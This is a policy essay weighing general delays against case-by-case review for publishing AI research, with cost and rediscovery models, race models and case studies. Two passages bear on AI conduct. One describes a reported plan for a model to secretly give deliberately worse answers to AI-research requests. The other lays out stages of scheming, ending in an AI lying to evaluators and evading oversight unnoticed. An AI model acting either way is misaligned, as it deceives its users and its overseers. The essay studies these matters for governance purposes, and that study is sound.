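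AI companies' own risk reports provide more recent examples. METR (2026), a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that dealt with AI research and development. Its review, published in May, found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about use of its model, and METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, question design and framing. Later in the year, METR compared the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with a private version and other internal data. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public version understated how much the company's progress was speeding up. People who had only the public version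 could hardly have discovered this.

Both examples also support the other side. METR is the kind of outside group that a limited-sharing stage might include, and it found problems that ordinary readers would have struggled to find. A small audience can do this well if it has the right skills and enough access. But METR took about three months to publish its objections to the February report, so a stage of a few weeks might end before the chosen readers had finished.

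Delays add up when one result depends on another. Suppose five laboratories work in sequence, each needing the result of the one before, and none is in another's trusted group. If every result spends six months in a limited-sharing stage, the fifth laboratory starts two years late, and the public sees its result two and a half years late. If the five results were independent, each would appear only six months late. People who want AI to slow down might welcome the longer delay, but it would also hold up safety research, and a company large enough to take all five steps itself would not have to wait between them.

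Limited sharing puts researchers outside large laboratories at a disadvantage. Whittlestone and Ovadya warn that less openness could give a few wealthy research groups and nations disproportionate control over AI. Trusted groups tend to form among people who already know each other, so a student at a small university is likely to receive results last. Whittlestone and Ovadya think well-established institutions could reduce this problem by taking decisions away from the laboratories, so that no company could use fear of misuse as an excuse to keep its advances to itself.

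A dispute in June 2026 showed how a restriction aimed at competitors can also affect academics, although it concerned using a model, not publishing research. Anthropic planned to have its Claude Fable 5 model give deliberately worse answers, without telling the user, to requests that appeared to be about developing advanced language models. Critics feared this would stop academics from testing the model or doing AI research in the public interest, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Within days the company agreed to make the limits visible and apologised for "the wrong tradeoff". Willison (2026), a blogger, welcomed the change but would have preferred the company to drop the limits altogether.

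This restriction was selective, so it is also an argument against leaving each judgement to the company concerned. Anthropic judged one case and, by its own account, got it wrong. Critics could object because the company had disclosed the plan in the document it published with the model. If Anthropic had quietly withheld a paper, they would have had less information on which to base an objection.

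### Whether researchers would comply

The claim that a broad rule reduces compliance is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. The closest test involved a much milder requirement than a delay. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the field's leading conferences, began requiring a broader impact statement with each submitted paper. The Montreal institute supported the idea but warned that it would do harm if the statement became an "ethics stamp" on poorly conceived research, written only to avoid rejection. A general rule would require far more of researchers than an extra paragraph, and most respondents to Zhang and colleagues' survey thought they must always share at least an outline of their methods.

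Defenders of a general rule can answer that it is easier to follow than case-by-case judgement, because it avoids the awkwardness of asking for secrecy. It also gives people practice, and a field that had never held anything back might handle its first dangerous result badly. Whittlestone and Ovadya wrote in 2019 that if much more harmful systems were likely to arrive soon, it could be worth developing publication procedures before anyone needed them.

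Some researchers would get around the rule. The Montreal institute has raised the danger of a "black market", in which strict norms push work into channels that nobody reviews. Such channels are easy to find in AI, where anyone can put a paper on a personal website or post code under a pseudonym. The institute also describes predatory journals, which charge inexperienced authors to publish and check very little. Work published in these ways would miss the peer review it gets now, as well as any review for danger.

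How serious this would be depends on how long the stage lasts and what researchers stand to lose. A thirty-day wait gives an author little reason to break the rules, especially if the main conferences refuse papers that have already appeared elsewhere. A year's wait could mean that a doctoral student misses out on a job. Being refused by conferences would hardly affect companies that don't need conference papers.

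Selective restriction has its own black market problem. Only authors whose work reviewers had restricted would have a reason to evade the system, and their papers are the ones that matter most. Under a general rule, most of the work that evaded it would be harmless, and evasion would mainly damage the work's quality. But selective restriction would give fewer authors a reason to evade, which makes them easier to watch. If many people broke a general rule, a dangerous paper would be harder to spot among all the harmless ones.

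### The case against even selective restriction

Some critics think that even restricting selected information goes too far. Ajeya Cotra of METR argued this in a 2026 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, after months of work on a report about the risk of AI companies losing control of their own systems. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all supplied information for the report, and each could remove whatever it chose from what METR published.

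Cotra describes a process that made it hard to discover anything unexpected. METR had to argue in advance that each piece of information it wanted to publish was closely connected to the risk, so its researchers first worked out the argument they expected to make, then wrote questions to fill in its parts. They could ask whether a model reasoned in a form other than readable English, because they already had that danger in mind. They couldn't ask a company to describe its training process in detail and then follow up on anything odd. A friend of Cotra's compared this to checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors.

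The companies' lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers before METR received what Cotra calls a "Very Official Response". For months afterwards, while the companies decided what to remove, only a tiny group inside METR could see and discuss everything that went into the report. When the group could talk to more of its peers, many new considerations came up. In a separate exercise, one METR employee tested a company's systems for three weeks and had to hide how it was going even from his own manager.

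In case-by-case judgement, whoever restricts a piece of information has to decide what outsiders don't need. According to Cotra, outsiders often can't say in advance what they will need, because the science of AI alignment is so immature that a detail of the training process may look irrelevant until someone with a different background sees it. A limited group has the same problem, since its members can discuss only what they have thought to ask about.

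The restrictions may have done less damage to the report than this suggests. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says in a note on redactions that, except where the text indicates otherwise, the companies removed nothing else important to its conclusions. That assurance applies only to the answers METR received, and Cotra's main concern is the questions it never asked. Her account is also one participant's recollection, and nobody ran the same exercise with full access for comparison.

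Anthropic cut much more from METR's next study of the company. Between August and October 2026, METR's researchers examined internal data and interviewed staff to find out how quickly Anthropic's models were improving. They estimated that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic then removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful, and that METR acknowledged the public would have to trust its judgement more than was ideal. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that the cuts included the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow further progress.

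McCandlish accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. Both sides have a point, because a reader needs to know what is speeding up the research to judge whether the estimate is sound, and a competitor could use the same information to catch up. The invented laboratory would face this problem if it announced that it could train models for a third of the usual cost but kept the method secret. The announcement would matter to anyone forecasting AI progress, but nobody outside the laboratory could test it.

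Cotra would prefer to let everyone see nearly all AI research, as part of a proposed agreement between the United States and China to regulate advanced AI together. She concedes that this would destroy extremely valuable company secrets and give away much of the American lead. She expects the world will probably have to settle for outside auditors with more limited access, the arrangement METR is trying to develop. Her argument for openness also depends heavily on the agreement, under which governments could see a dangerous line of research and ban it. Without such an agreement, publishing the cheaper training method would give it to every developer, and nobody would have the power to stop them from using it.

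## Comparing the two rules with numbers

The arguments for both rules depend on quantities that nobody seems to have measured, such as how many results are dangerous and how often reviewers miss one. A simple mathematical model can show which of these quantities matter most. The one used here is only an illustration, with invented figures and no published source.

### What each rule costs

The model has six quantities:

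- *p* is the share of results that are dangerous.
- *B* is the harm that a delay averts for each dangerous result, on average.
- *d* is the cost of delaying one result.
- *c* is the cost of reviewing one result.
- *m* is the share of dangerous results that reviewers miss.
- *f* is the share of harmless results that reviewers wrongly hold back.

A general rule delays everything, so it costs *d* per result, and no dangerous result gets out early. Case-by-case judgement costs *c* per result for the review. Reviewers then delay the dangerous results they catch, which are a share *p*(1 − *m*) of the total, and the harmless ones they wrongly suspect, which are a share (1 − *p*)*f*. They also let through a share *pm*, and each of those does harm *B* that a delay would have averted. The general rule is cheaper when

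*d* < *c* + *d*[*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*] + *pmB*

Moving the delay costs to one side gives

*pmB* + *c* > *d*[1 − *p*(1 − *m*) − (1 − *p*)*f*]

The left side is what the general rule saves on each result, which is the harm from dangerous results that reviewers would have missed plus the cost of the review. The right side is the extra delay. The bracket on the right is the share of results that reviewers would have published straight away, all of which the general rule holds back.

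Suppose that 1% of results are dangerous, that reviewers miss 30% of those and wrongly hold back 5% of the harmless ones, and that a review is a tenth as burdensome as a delay. Out of 10,000 results, 100 are dangerous, and reviewers catch 70 of them. They also hold back 495 harmless results. The remaining 9,435, including the 30 dangerous ones they missed, are published at once. The general rule delays all 9,435 to stop those 30, but it avoids 10,000 reviews, which are together as burdensome as 1,000 delays. It is the better rule if each missed result would do more harm than about 281 delays (*B* > 281*d*). If the general stage also ends in a review, no reviews are avoided, and the threshold rises to about 315*d*.

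With these figures, publishing everything without review is the best policy when *B* is below about 22*d*, and case-by-case judgement is best when *B* is between about 22*d* and 281*d*.

The threshold depends heavily on *p* and *m*. The table shows how large *B* must be for the general rule to do better than case-by-case judgement, with the other figures unchanged.

| Share of results that are dangerous | Reviewers miss 10% | Reviewers miss 30% | Reviewers miss 60% |
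|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8,492*d* | 2,831*d* | 1,416*d* |
| 1% | 842*d* | 281*d* | 141*d* |
| 10% | 77*d* | 26*d* | 14*d* |
| 50% | 8.5*d* | 3.5*d* | 2.3*d* |

People who count only deliberate misuse as dangerous will use the top rows, where a general rule is justified only if the harms are enormous, while people who count anything that speeds up AI will use the bottom row. Much of their disagreement is therefore about what *p* measures. But using the bottom row also means using a lower *B*, because an average efficiency paper does far less harm than instructions for a weapon.

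*B* is an average, and a few results may account for most of it. Suppose a delay averts harm worth a million *d* for one dangerous result in a thousand, and only 50*d* for each of the others. The average is then about 1,050*d*, well above the threshold of 281*d*. But if reviewers miss only 3% of the worst results, case-by-case judgement is again the better rule, even if they still miss 30% of the rest. The comparison depends more on the share of the harm that reviewers miss than on the share of papers they miss.

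In the model, a delay brings the full benefit *B* even when nobody has noticed that the result is dangerous, which favours the general rule. If an unnoticed danger gets only half the benefit, because nobody prepares for it, a general rule without any review averts less harm than case-by-case judgement and delays more results, so no value of *B* can justify it. If reviewers also examine every result during the stage, the general rule can still be worthwhile, but only when *B* exceeds about 630*d*. The model also uses the same *d* for both rules, although delays add up when researchers are all waiting for each other's work.

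### When several groups hold the same result

The comparison so far assumes that a single panel judges each result. In practice, several laboratories may have the same result, and any of them can publish it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes an imagined case in which scientists accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publication is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and the details soon spread. In a real case from the late 1970s, staff at the magazine *The Progressive* pieced together the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb and published it, although every government that knew the mechanism had chosen to keep it secret.

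If *k* groups each wrongly judge a dangerous result safe with probability *q*, and their errors are independent, the probability that at least one publishes it is 1 − (1 − *q*)*ᵏ*. When *q* is 10%, this probability is 10% for one group, 41% for five and 65% for ten. This effect, called the unilateralist's curse, doesn't require selfishness or a bias towards publishing. In the model built by Bostrom and colleagues, everyone wants the common good and is as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic, but only the most optimistic estimate determines the outcome.

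The curse raises *m*, the share of dangerous results that get through. Five laboratories that each miss 10% will together let through 41%, which lowers the cost model's threshold for a general rule from 842*d* to about 206*d*. If the five decide by majority vote, a dangerous result gets out only when at least three are wrong, which happens 0.9% of the time, and the threshold rises to about 9,800*d*. So the curse counts against separate judgements, and it supports joint judgement of each result at least as well as it supports a general rule. Reviewers with the same training tend to make the same mistakes, so real panels would do less well than this, but shared mistakes also weaken the curse.

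A joint decision can also wrongly hold back harmless results if everyone has a veto. If each of five groups wrongly objects to 5% of harmless results, 23% of harmless results will draw at least one objection. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the unilateralist's curse in reverse. Conjecture's policy has this weakness because it requires every member to agree before a secret project becomes less restricted.

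A general rule does little about the curse if only one laboratory adopts it. With the other four still judging for themselves, the chance that someone publishes the dangerous result falls from 41% to 34%.

Something like this happened with finished models in April 2026. Anthropic kept Mythos from the public, while OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which appeared to be similarly capable of carrying out a cyberattack, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI relied on safeguards that make the model refuse dangerous requests from ordinary users. That may have been the right decision, but outside testers could not properly check the final version of the safeguards. Either way, withholding Mythos could not determine whether the public got a model with such abilities.

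Groups that cannot confer can still reduce the curse by demanding stronger evidence before they act. Bostrom and colleagues consider a case where the true values of possible actions and the errors in estimating them both have a standard deviation of 1. With two groups, each should act only if it estimates the value at more than 0.54, and with four groups, only if it estimates the value at more than 1. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* similarly argues that the curse does not affect people who allow for their own fallibility. Choosing the right threshold requires some idea of how many others have the same result, which a laboratory working in secret may not know. Conferring is also difficult when the dispute is about whether to share information, because asking for a second opinion means revealing it to somebody.

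*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people who defied their contemporaries have often done the world good. Bostrom and colleagues raise the same problem with the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most of his colleagues with access would presumably have voted against it. They reply that successes may be easier to remember than failures. They also suggest that earlier societies put so much pressure on people to conform that the curse was a useful counterweight. Academic machine learning has little such pressure against publishing, so the second reply applies well there, but it applies less well to companies, which have commercial reasons not to publish.

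### Rediscovery and the length of a stage

A limited-sharing stage gains little time if someone else soon publishes the same result. Leibowicz and colleagues reported that participants at the 2019 dinner, where researchers acted as a review panel, thought a decision not to publish might delay similar work by only a few months or years. They suggested thinking about what people could do with the delay, since one organisation could hardly expect to prevent publication altogether.

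Rediscovery time is how long others take to find the same result independently. Suppose that they find it at a constant rate *r*, so that the average wait is 1/*r*, and publish immediately. The chance that nobody has found it after time *t* is *e*^(−*rt*). Adding up these chances over a stage of length *T* gives the average time gained:

(1 − *e*^(−*rT*))/*r*

If rediscovery takes six months on average, a twelve-month stage gains about five months.

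| Length of stage | Months gained if rediscovery averages 3 months | If it averages 6 months | If it averages 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 3 months | 1.9 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| 6 months | 2.6 | 3.8 | 5.3 |
| 12 months | 2.9 | 5.2 | 9.4 |
| 24 months | 3.0 | 5.9 | 15.2 |

The longer a stage lasts, the more of its value it can lose to rediscovery, from almost none for a short stage to most of it for a long one. If rediscovery takes six months on average, extending a stage from one year to two gains less than a month.

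There is some evidence for a constant rate. *Communism and the Incentive to Share in Science* (Heesen, 2017) cites studies which found that patents, and papers in physics, biology, psychology and logic, appear in roughly the pattern such a rate would produce. The rates of separate groups add together. If five groups would each take an average of 30 months to rediscover a result, the first rediscovery will come after six months on average, so results on popular problems are hard to keep secret. The rate can also change during a stage. A rumour that the invented laboratory has cut its training costs by two-thirds would send others looking for the method, and if AI tools doubled the speed of research, a six-month average would fall to three.

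The formula describes a laboratory that acts alone. Under a general rule that everyone obeyed, the second group would also have to put its own result through a stage, so the first group's twelve-month stage would gain the full twelve months. Rediscovery would then matter mainly outside the rule, for example in another country's laboratory or among people who used the method without publishing it.

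If someone else publishes the result first, the people who would benefit from it don't wait as long, so rediscovery lowers *d* as well as *B*. It doesn't lower the cost of the review.

### How far followers trail the leaders

Measurements of rediscovery time for individual AI results are hard to find. The nearest substitute is the lag between the best closed models, which people can use only through the developer, and the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared scores on one index on 3 December 2026. The leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China, matched a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. For the leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, the lag was 177 days. Three earlier flagship models were 71 to 130 days behind when their weights were released.

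Other estimates of the gap in general ability are similar or somewhat longer. In May 2026, the research group Epoch AI published an analysis that found an average gap of four months since January. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, a September article in Tom's Hardware, reported that Mozilla had calculated a gap of 4.4 months from data on how long a task models can complete. But CAISI, the US government body that tests AI models, estimated in spring 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leaders, while DeepSeek itself claimed three to six. Some of the difference comes from the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see.

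In the summer of 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured a gap of 4 to 7 months between leading open-weight models and the best closed models in finding and exploiting software flaws, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* treats this gap as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare before others get similar abilities without safeguards. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported a gap at the upper end of the 4-to-7-month range.

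An average can obscure a sudden advance by the leading models. AISI warned that its figure did not predict how soon open-weight models would match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which had made some of the largest advances it had seen. In July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 performed significantly below the newest closed models. Some people who can download a model may also be unable to run it. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Tom's Hardware noted that Mozilla's recommended set-up used at least 64 specialised chips.

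If rediscovery took between three and eight months on average, a twelve-month stage would gain about three to six months. These gaps are only a rough guide, however, and could overstate or understate the time rediscovery takes. They measure the time between public releases, and Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Followers also learn from what leaders publish. A White House official said in April 2026 that Chinese groups were copying American models on an "industrial scale" by training on their output, Transformer reported. Without such help, catching up would take longer. On the other hand, a single good idea may take a researcher only an afternoon to find, far less than the months of training, and the chips, needed to match a whole model. Laboratories short of chips also have a strong reason to look for a method like the invented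 laboratory's.

### Whether rivals would share

In a limited-sharing stage, researchers show their results to possible competitors. Philosophers of science have modelled why anyone would do this when usually only the first group to publish a discovery gets the credit. Strevens (2017), in *Scientific Sharing, Communism, and the Social Contract*, argues that sharing benefits society by speeding up discovery, but each group does best if it keeps quiet while the others share. In his model, information that speeds up every group by the same factor raises each group's chance of succeeding without changing who is likely to come first. All the groups would therefore benefit from an agreement to share everything.

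Heesen argues that scientists often need no agreement, because they can publish a project in stages and claim credit for each. Whether this works depends on the credit for each stage multiplied by the rate at which a scientist completes it. If this product never rises from an earlier stage to a later one, publishing every stage immediately is the only equilibrium, which means that a scientist who delays a stage while the others publish immediately expects less credit.

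The result reverses when the last stage is easy and well rewarded. In one of Heesen's examples, two equally fast scientists compete on a project with two stages, each worth 16 units of credit, and the second stage takes a third as long as the first. If both publish the first stage, each expects 16 units. A scientist who hides it while the other publishes expects 17. Both therefore hide it, and each still expects only 16, but the work takes longer.

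AI companies look more like this second case. *Openness Norms in AGI Development* argues that most of the value in building very capable AI goes to whoever finishes, so companies have little reason to publish the steps on the way. Strevens's agreement also becomes less attractive if sharing helps one company catch up with another, and successful companies tend to believe they are ahead. The post makes an exception for safety research, which rivals could agree to share because it seldom changes who wins. That requires separating safety research from capabilities research, which can be difficult. For example, interpretability research helped inspire the Hyena architecture.

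Both models explain when researchers will share, but neither includes harm to outsiders from publication, so they can't show that a result ought to be public. They do suggest that university researchers would accept a limited-sharing stage more readily if it protected their credit, and that companies would need a stronger reason to show each other their efficiency methods.

Other models deal with what rivals know about each other's progress. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some level of ability and can go faster by taking fewer precautions, which makes a disaster more likely if it wins. In a case with two teams, each considers the other's victory as bad as a disaster, and the possible range of ability is twice as wide as the range of precautions. The formulas then give no chance of disaster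 if neither team knows any abilities, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both. The risk is highest when each knows both because a team that sees a close rival behind it takes fewer precautions to stay ahead.

This seems to favour secrecy, but it depends on the strong assumption that even the smallest lead guarantees victory. In *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager let chance affect who wins. They find that open knowledge of abilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when small leads are highly decisive. Otherwise, open knowledge tends to make the race safer, because teams that discover they are far apart compete less, and this outweighs the danger from teams that discover they are close.

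These race models are about what laboratories know of their rivals' capabilities, and a laboratory can reveal its capabilities without revealing its methods. The invented laboratory could announce its lower training cost and share the paper only within a limited group. That could calm or alarm its rivals, depending on how far behind they are and how much a small lead is worth, both of which the models take as given.

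## The basis for judging a single result

Under either rule, someone eventually has to decide who may see a particular result. That reviewer could apply different tests, and the same paper can pass one and fail another. The reviewer could consider the capability the result creates, or its counterfactual effect, which is the difference publication makes given what others already know or would soon find. A reviewer worried about losing control of AI might instead ask whether the result helps safety research more than it speeds up AI in general.

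### Attackers and defenders

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) gives a way to judge results that people might deliberately misuse. Publishing such a result can help both attackers and defenders, so the reviewer estimates which side gains more. The estimate covers only security, and a result that makes misuse slightly easier may still be worth publishing for its other benefits.

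The reviewer starts by asking what attackers would know without the paper. Some could make the discovery themselves, and others could learn it from them. If most attackers would get the knowledge anyway, publication gives them little. Shevlane and Dafoe exclude the argument, often made by researchers, that another group will soon publish the same thing. They want researchers to ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" If five laboratories each published a dangerous result because they expected the other four to do so, their own decisions would make those expectations correct.

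Attackers also have to be able to use what they learn. They may never read the paper, or may not understand it. A paper is more dangerous if it contains everything they need than if they still have to find money, equipment and further knowledge. Defensive work can help them too, since the design of a detector shows what they have to avoid.

The people who gain most from a publication are therefore skilled enough to apply the result but not to have found it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of skill a "Goldilocks zone". If only a handful of the world's best scientists could have made the discovery, the zone includes nearly everyone able to understand it. If the publication includes a program that anyone can run, the zone extends to people with almost no skill. A single AI paper can have several zones, because the idea helps experts most, the code helps less capable groups, and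 the weights help people who can't afford to train the model.

For defenders, the reviewer asks the same questions about prior knowledge and ability, and also whether publication would lead to a fix. If the purpose is to raise the alarm, a warning is valuable when a system has many hidden weaknesses but nearly useless when there is one obvious way to abuse it, because defenders already know about the problem. The reviewer also considers how many more people would work on a solution, whether one exists, and how hard it would be to get it adopted. A company can change the code of its own website, but a solution that requires millions of people to change their habits may never be adopted.

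A dispute about locks shows why the last step matters. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only simple and complete remedy was to give up master keys, which would have meant changing the locks building by building. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible. Publishing a flaw in this way was normal in computer security, but software flaws are much cheaper to repair.

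### Why openness protects less in AI

Many of the arguments made in 2019 for publishing risky AI research came from computer security. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes fake news, and published the research with code. The team argued that malicious people could easily build such a model and that defenders needed to study the threat. A student who had replicated GPT-2 criticised OpenAI's delay of several months, noting that security researchers often wait only about a month.

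For software, these arguments are often sound. Programmers can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. Attackers are also fairly likely to find a flaw on their own, because finding one is normally easier than making a scientific discovery. A one-month delay works because a month is often enough to finish the repair.

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI misuse more often exploits the way people deal with each other. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is useful and which nobody can patch. Some researchers proposed simply warning the public about fake text. But people who become more suspicious may also stop believing true information, and each of them has to spend effort on checking.

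Automatic detection is only a partial solution. Grover could both write fake articles and detect them. But when its developers removed the articles that the detector caught, the rest were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many of the new examples. An attacker with a copy of the detector could filter articles in the same way. Even an accurate detector may be impractical. Catching the false executive might have required software that monitored telephone calls, used a lot of computing power and sometimes flagged ordinary conversations.

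Defenders may also learn less from an AI paper than attackers do. The defender of a platform such as Facebook is a company with many AI researchers, who are more likely than most attackers to discover the result independently. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication will reduce security in a significant fraction of the AI cases where misuse is a concern. They reason from examples, so the size of that fraction is unknown. Their contrast between AI and software is weakest for AI that finds software flaws, since defenders can patch those flaws.

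The invented laboratory's cheaper training method fits this framework badly. It doesn't enable any particular attack, so there is no weakness to repair and no defender to warn. An appendix to the paper suggests extending the framework to unintended harm, with careless users in place of attackers, and delaying publication until someone has fixed the technology. But the worry about the training method is that it works as intended, so there is no defect to fix.

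### Judging by capability

A reviewer who judges by capability has to decide what to compare the result with. Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) recommends focusing on the marginal increase in capability, meaning what the paper under review adds to existing work. Otherwise every paper on face recognition would repeat the same warnings about surveillance. Researchers reporting a small improvement could cite an earlier discussion of the risks, while those reporting a breakthrough would write a substantial one of their own.

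Shevlane and Dafoe prefer to assess a whole line of research, including the models and methods likely to follow. When OpenAI held back GPT-2, critics objected that its text was too hard to control to be useful for propaganda. Later models, including Grover, let the user guide the text by supplying a headline. A reviewer who had looked only at GPT-2 would have been reassured by a weakness that other researchers soon began to remove.

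Each approach tends towards a different error. Reviewers who consider only what each paper adds will pass a long series of small efficiency gains. The Partnership on AI acknowledges that a small step can push a technology past the point where harmful use becomes widespread, and leaves such cases to a separate risk review. Judging the whole strand of research avoids the first error, but most strands of AI research lead to something worrying if a reviewer looks far enough ahead.

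Pistillo and Stix (2024), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, propose a finer scale in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*. They divide a dangerous capability into "precursory capabilities", the simpler skills it requires. In their analogy, a burglar must be able to handle tools before he can pick locks, and pick locks before he can empty a vault. Developers would agree on the steps towards each dangerous capability and group them into zones. The last zone ends at a red line, a level of risk that is unacceptable without adequate safeguards.

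Their worked example is scheming, in which an AI system secretly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. In the early steps, the system can reason about itself and about the fact that others can affect it. Later it can reason about who oversees it and how its goals differ from theirs, and then about the need to weaken or evade that oversight. Closer to the red line, it can lie about its goals and abilities during tests, and eventually do so under strong oversight without anyone noticing.

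The sharing rule depends on the zone. A developer tells a government institute that tests AI as soon as the developer's tests find one of these skills, and before it releases the model. The closer the skill is to the red line, the more strictly the institute protects the information, classifying it if necessary. The institute also warns similar institutes abroad if they can keep the information secure. Pistillo and Stix chose these institutes because they don't compete with developers and mostly have no power to punish them. Early reporting would be a real change from the practice they describe. For example, OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and published its risk assessment in August.

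This amounts to a limited-sharing stage for news about what a model can do. Pistillo and Stix do not discuss what the public should learn. Their scheme works only if developers can list the steps correctly in advance, and OpenAI has said it could not predict new capabilities from the metric it tracked during training. The early zones may give little warning, since most useful AI systems can pursue goals to some extent. The scheme also has no obvious place for the cheaper training method, which lets every developer reach all the steps sooner but adds no step of its own.

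### Judging by the difference publication makes

The counterfactual test gives different answers depending on whether the reviewer treats other laboratories' behaviour as fixed. If rediscovery takes six months on average, a twelve-month limited-sharing stage delays wider access by about five months when others publish freely, but by the full twelve when they all follow the same rule. Shevlane and Dafoe would have the reviewer use the twelve-month figure.

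The five-month figure is the better prediction for a laboratory acting alone, while the twelve-month figure is the better guide for anyone writing a common rule. Problems arise when a reviewer uses one in place of the other. A laboratory may give up credit and outside criticism for a delay that rivals soon cut short if it assumes everyone else will cooperate. A conference that assumes nobody will cooperate may reject a rule that would have worked, since most authors want to publish there.

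*Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, suggests a way to estimate a result's effect on competitors. Researchers imagine that another group has released the work and that they didn't have it, then ask whether it would change their thinking, help them build more powerful AI or pressure them to hurry. People can probably predict their own reaction better than a rival's. The exercise could still mislead the leading laboratory, which may have less to learn from the result than its competitors do.

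### Balancing safety against speed

The third test matters most for research meant to improve safety. Two alignment researchers examined it for interpretability research and concluded that there is no general answer. In their view, the decision depends on how much a particular finding helps alignment relative to capabilities. They recommended first showing findings that could greatly advance capabilities to a few trusted people and organisations, and publishing the rest widely.

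They described three ways in which interpretability could speed up AI. A finding might itself improve a model, give someone else an idea for a better design, or become a tool that helps developers test changes faster. They knew of no finding that had itself improved a model. But they thought interpretability had done little for capabilities mainly because it was not yet very good, and that better tools would probably help safety and capabilities in proportion. If so, the most valuable safety results will also be the hardest to clear for publication.

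The two researchers ranked kinds of work by risk. They put foundational insights at the top because these can change how people design and train models. Methods for detecting something inside a model seemed less risky to them, and another example of a known mechanism seemed hardly risky. They also expected a few results to account for most of the effect, good or bad. A laboratory that has published five minor findings without harm has therefore learned little about the effects of publishing a major one.

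Colleagues they consulted disagreed. One thought almost all interpretability work should be public and that the field had bigger things to worry about. Another expected that the level of understanding needed for alignment would also greatly improve capabilities, and wanted the field to set up secure ways of sharing before it had anything to keep secret. A third thought the choice of project mattered more than the decision to publish, since a result too harmful to release was probably not worth pursuing.

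Critics in the discussion that followed also disagreed about how interpretability advances. Keeping research within a small group would do moderate harm if progress depends on one great insight, but would stop most progress if it depends on thousands of users improving shared software. One critic preferred a future in which capabilities arrived six months sooner but everyone could easily look inside their models. Another commenter proposed narrower research as a compromise, arguing that work on understanding a model's values would help alignment more than it helped anyone build a faster model. The reply was that narrow research is less likely to reveal problems nobody knew to look for.

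### The Hungry Hungry Hippos case

*Hungry Hungry Hippos*, a paper from December 2022, is a hard test of whether reviewers can foresee such effects. It introduced H3, a language model design and forerunner of the Hyena architecture. Standard language models use attention, which compares each word in a text with the others, so the computing needed grows with the square of the text's length. H3 relies mainly on another component, for which computing grows with *n* log *n* for a text of *n* words. When a text grows from 1,000 to 100,000 words, the computing needed for attention rises 10,000-fold, while *n* log *n* rises only about 170-fold.

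The paper credited Anthropic's interpretability research on "induction heads" as an inspiration. These are parts of a model that detect when a word has appeared earlier in the text and predict whatever followed it last time. Anthropic's researchers had studied them to explain how models learn from the text in their prompts.

A reviewer of the Anthropic research could have seen that it explained something attention does well, and that anyone designing a substitute for attention would want to match that ability. The reviewer could also have known that people were already looking for substitutes, since H3 takes its name from earlier papers in the same line of work. Nobody could have predicted which group would use the finding, or whether its design would succeed. The worry that a finding could help model designers applies to almost any good explanation of how language models work. Acting on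 it would have meant restricting most interpretability research, which would amount to a general rule for that field.

It is also unclear how much harm the finding did. In 2023 one of the two alignment researchers wrote that, as far as he knew, no capability advance credited to interpretability had contributed to a leading model. Attempts to build extra structure into neural networks rarely survive at larger scale. He added that the lack of such a case was weak evidence of safety, because few advances of any kind last and a single success could have a very large effect.

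The record looks less reassuring now. The later Mamba architecture built on H3, and companies including AI21 and Nvidia have released language models that combine Mamba components with attention. But an acknowledgement in a paper doesn't show that the researchers would have failed without the work they cite. The H3 researchers were already trying to improve this kind of component, so the interpretability research may have saved them some time or only helped them explain what they were doing.

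### Procedures for reviewers

The Partnership on AI proposed six practices, aimed at different people in the research process:

1. Authors report what their paper contributes, why they did the work, its possible consequences and how much computing it used.
2. Researchers make discussion of consequences a normal part of their work.
3. Research leaders review possible consequences early, including when a project is only an idea.
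4. Leaders praise people who point out harmful consequences.
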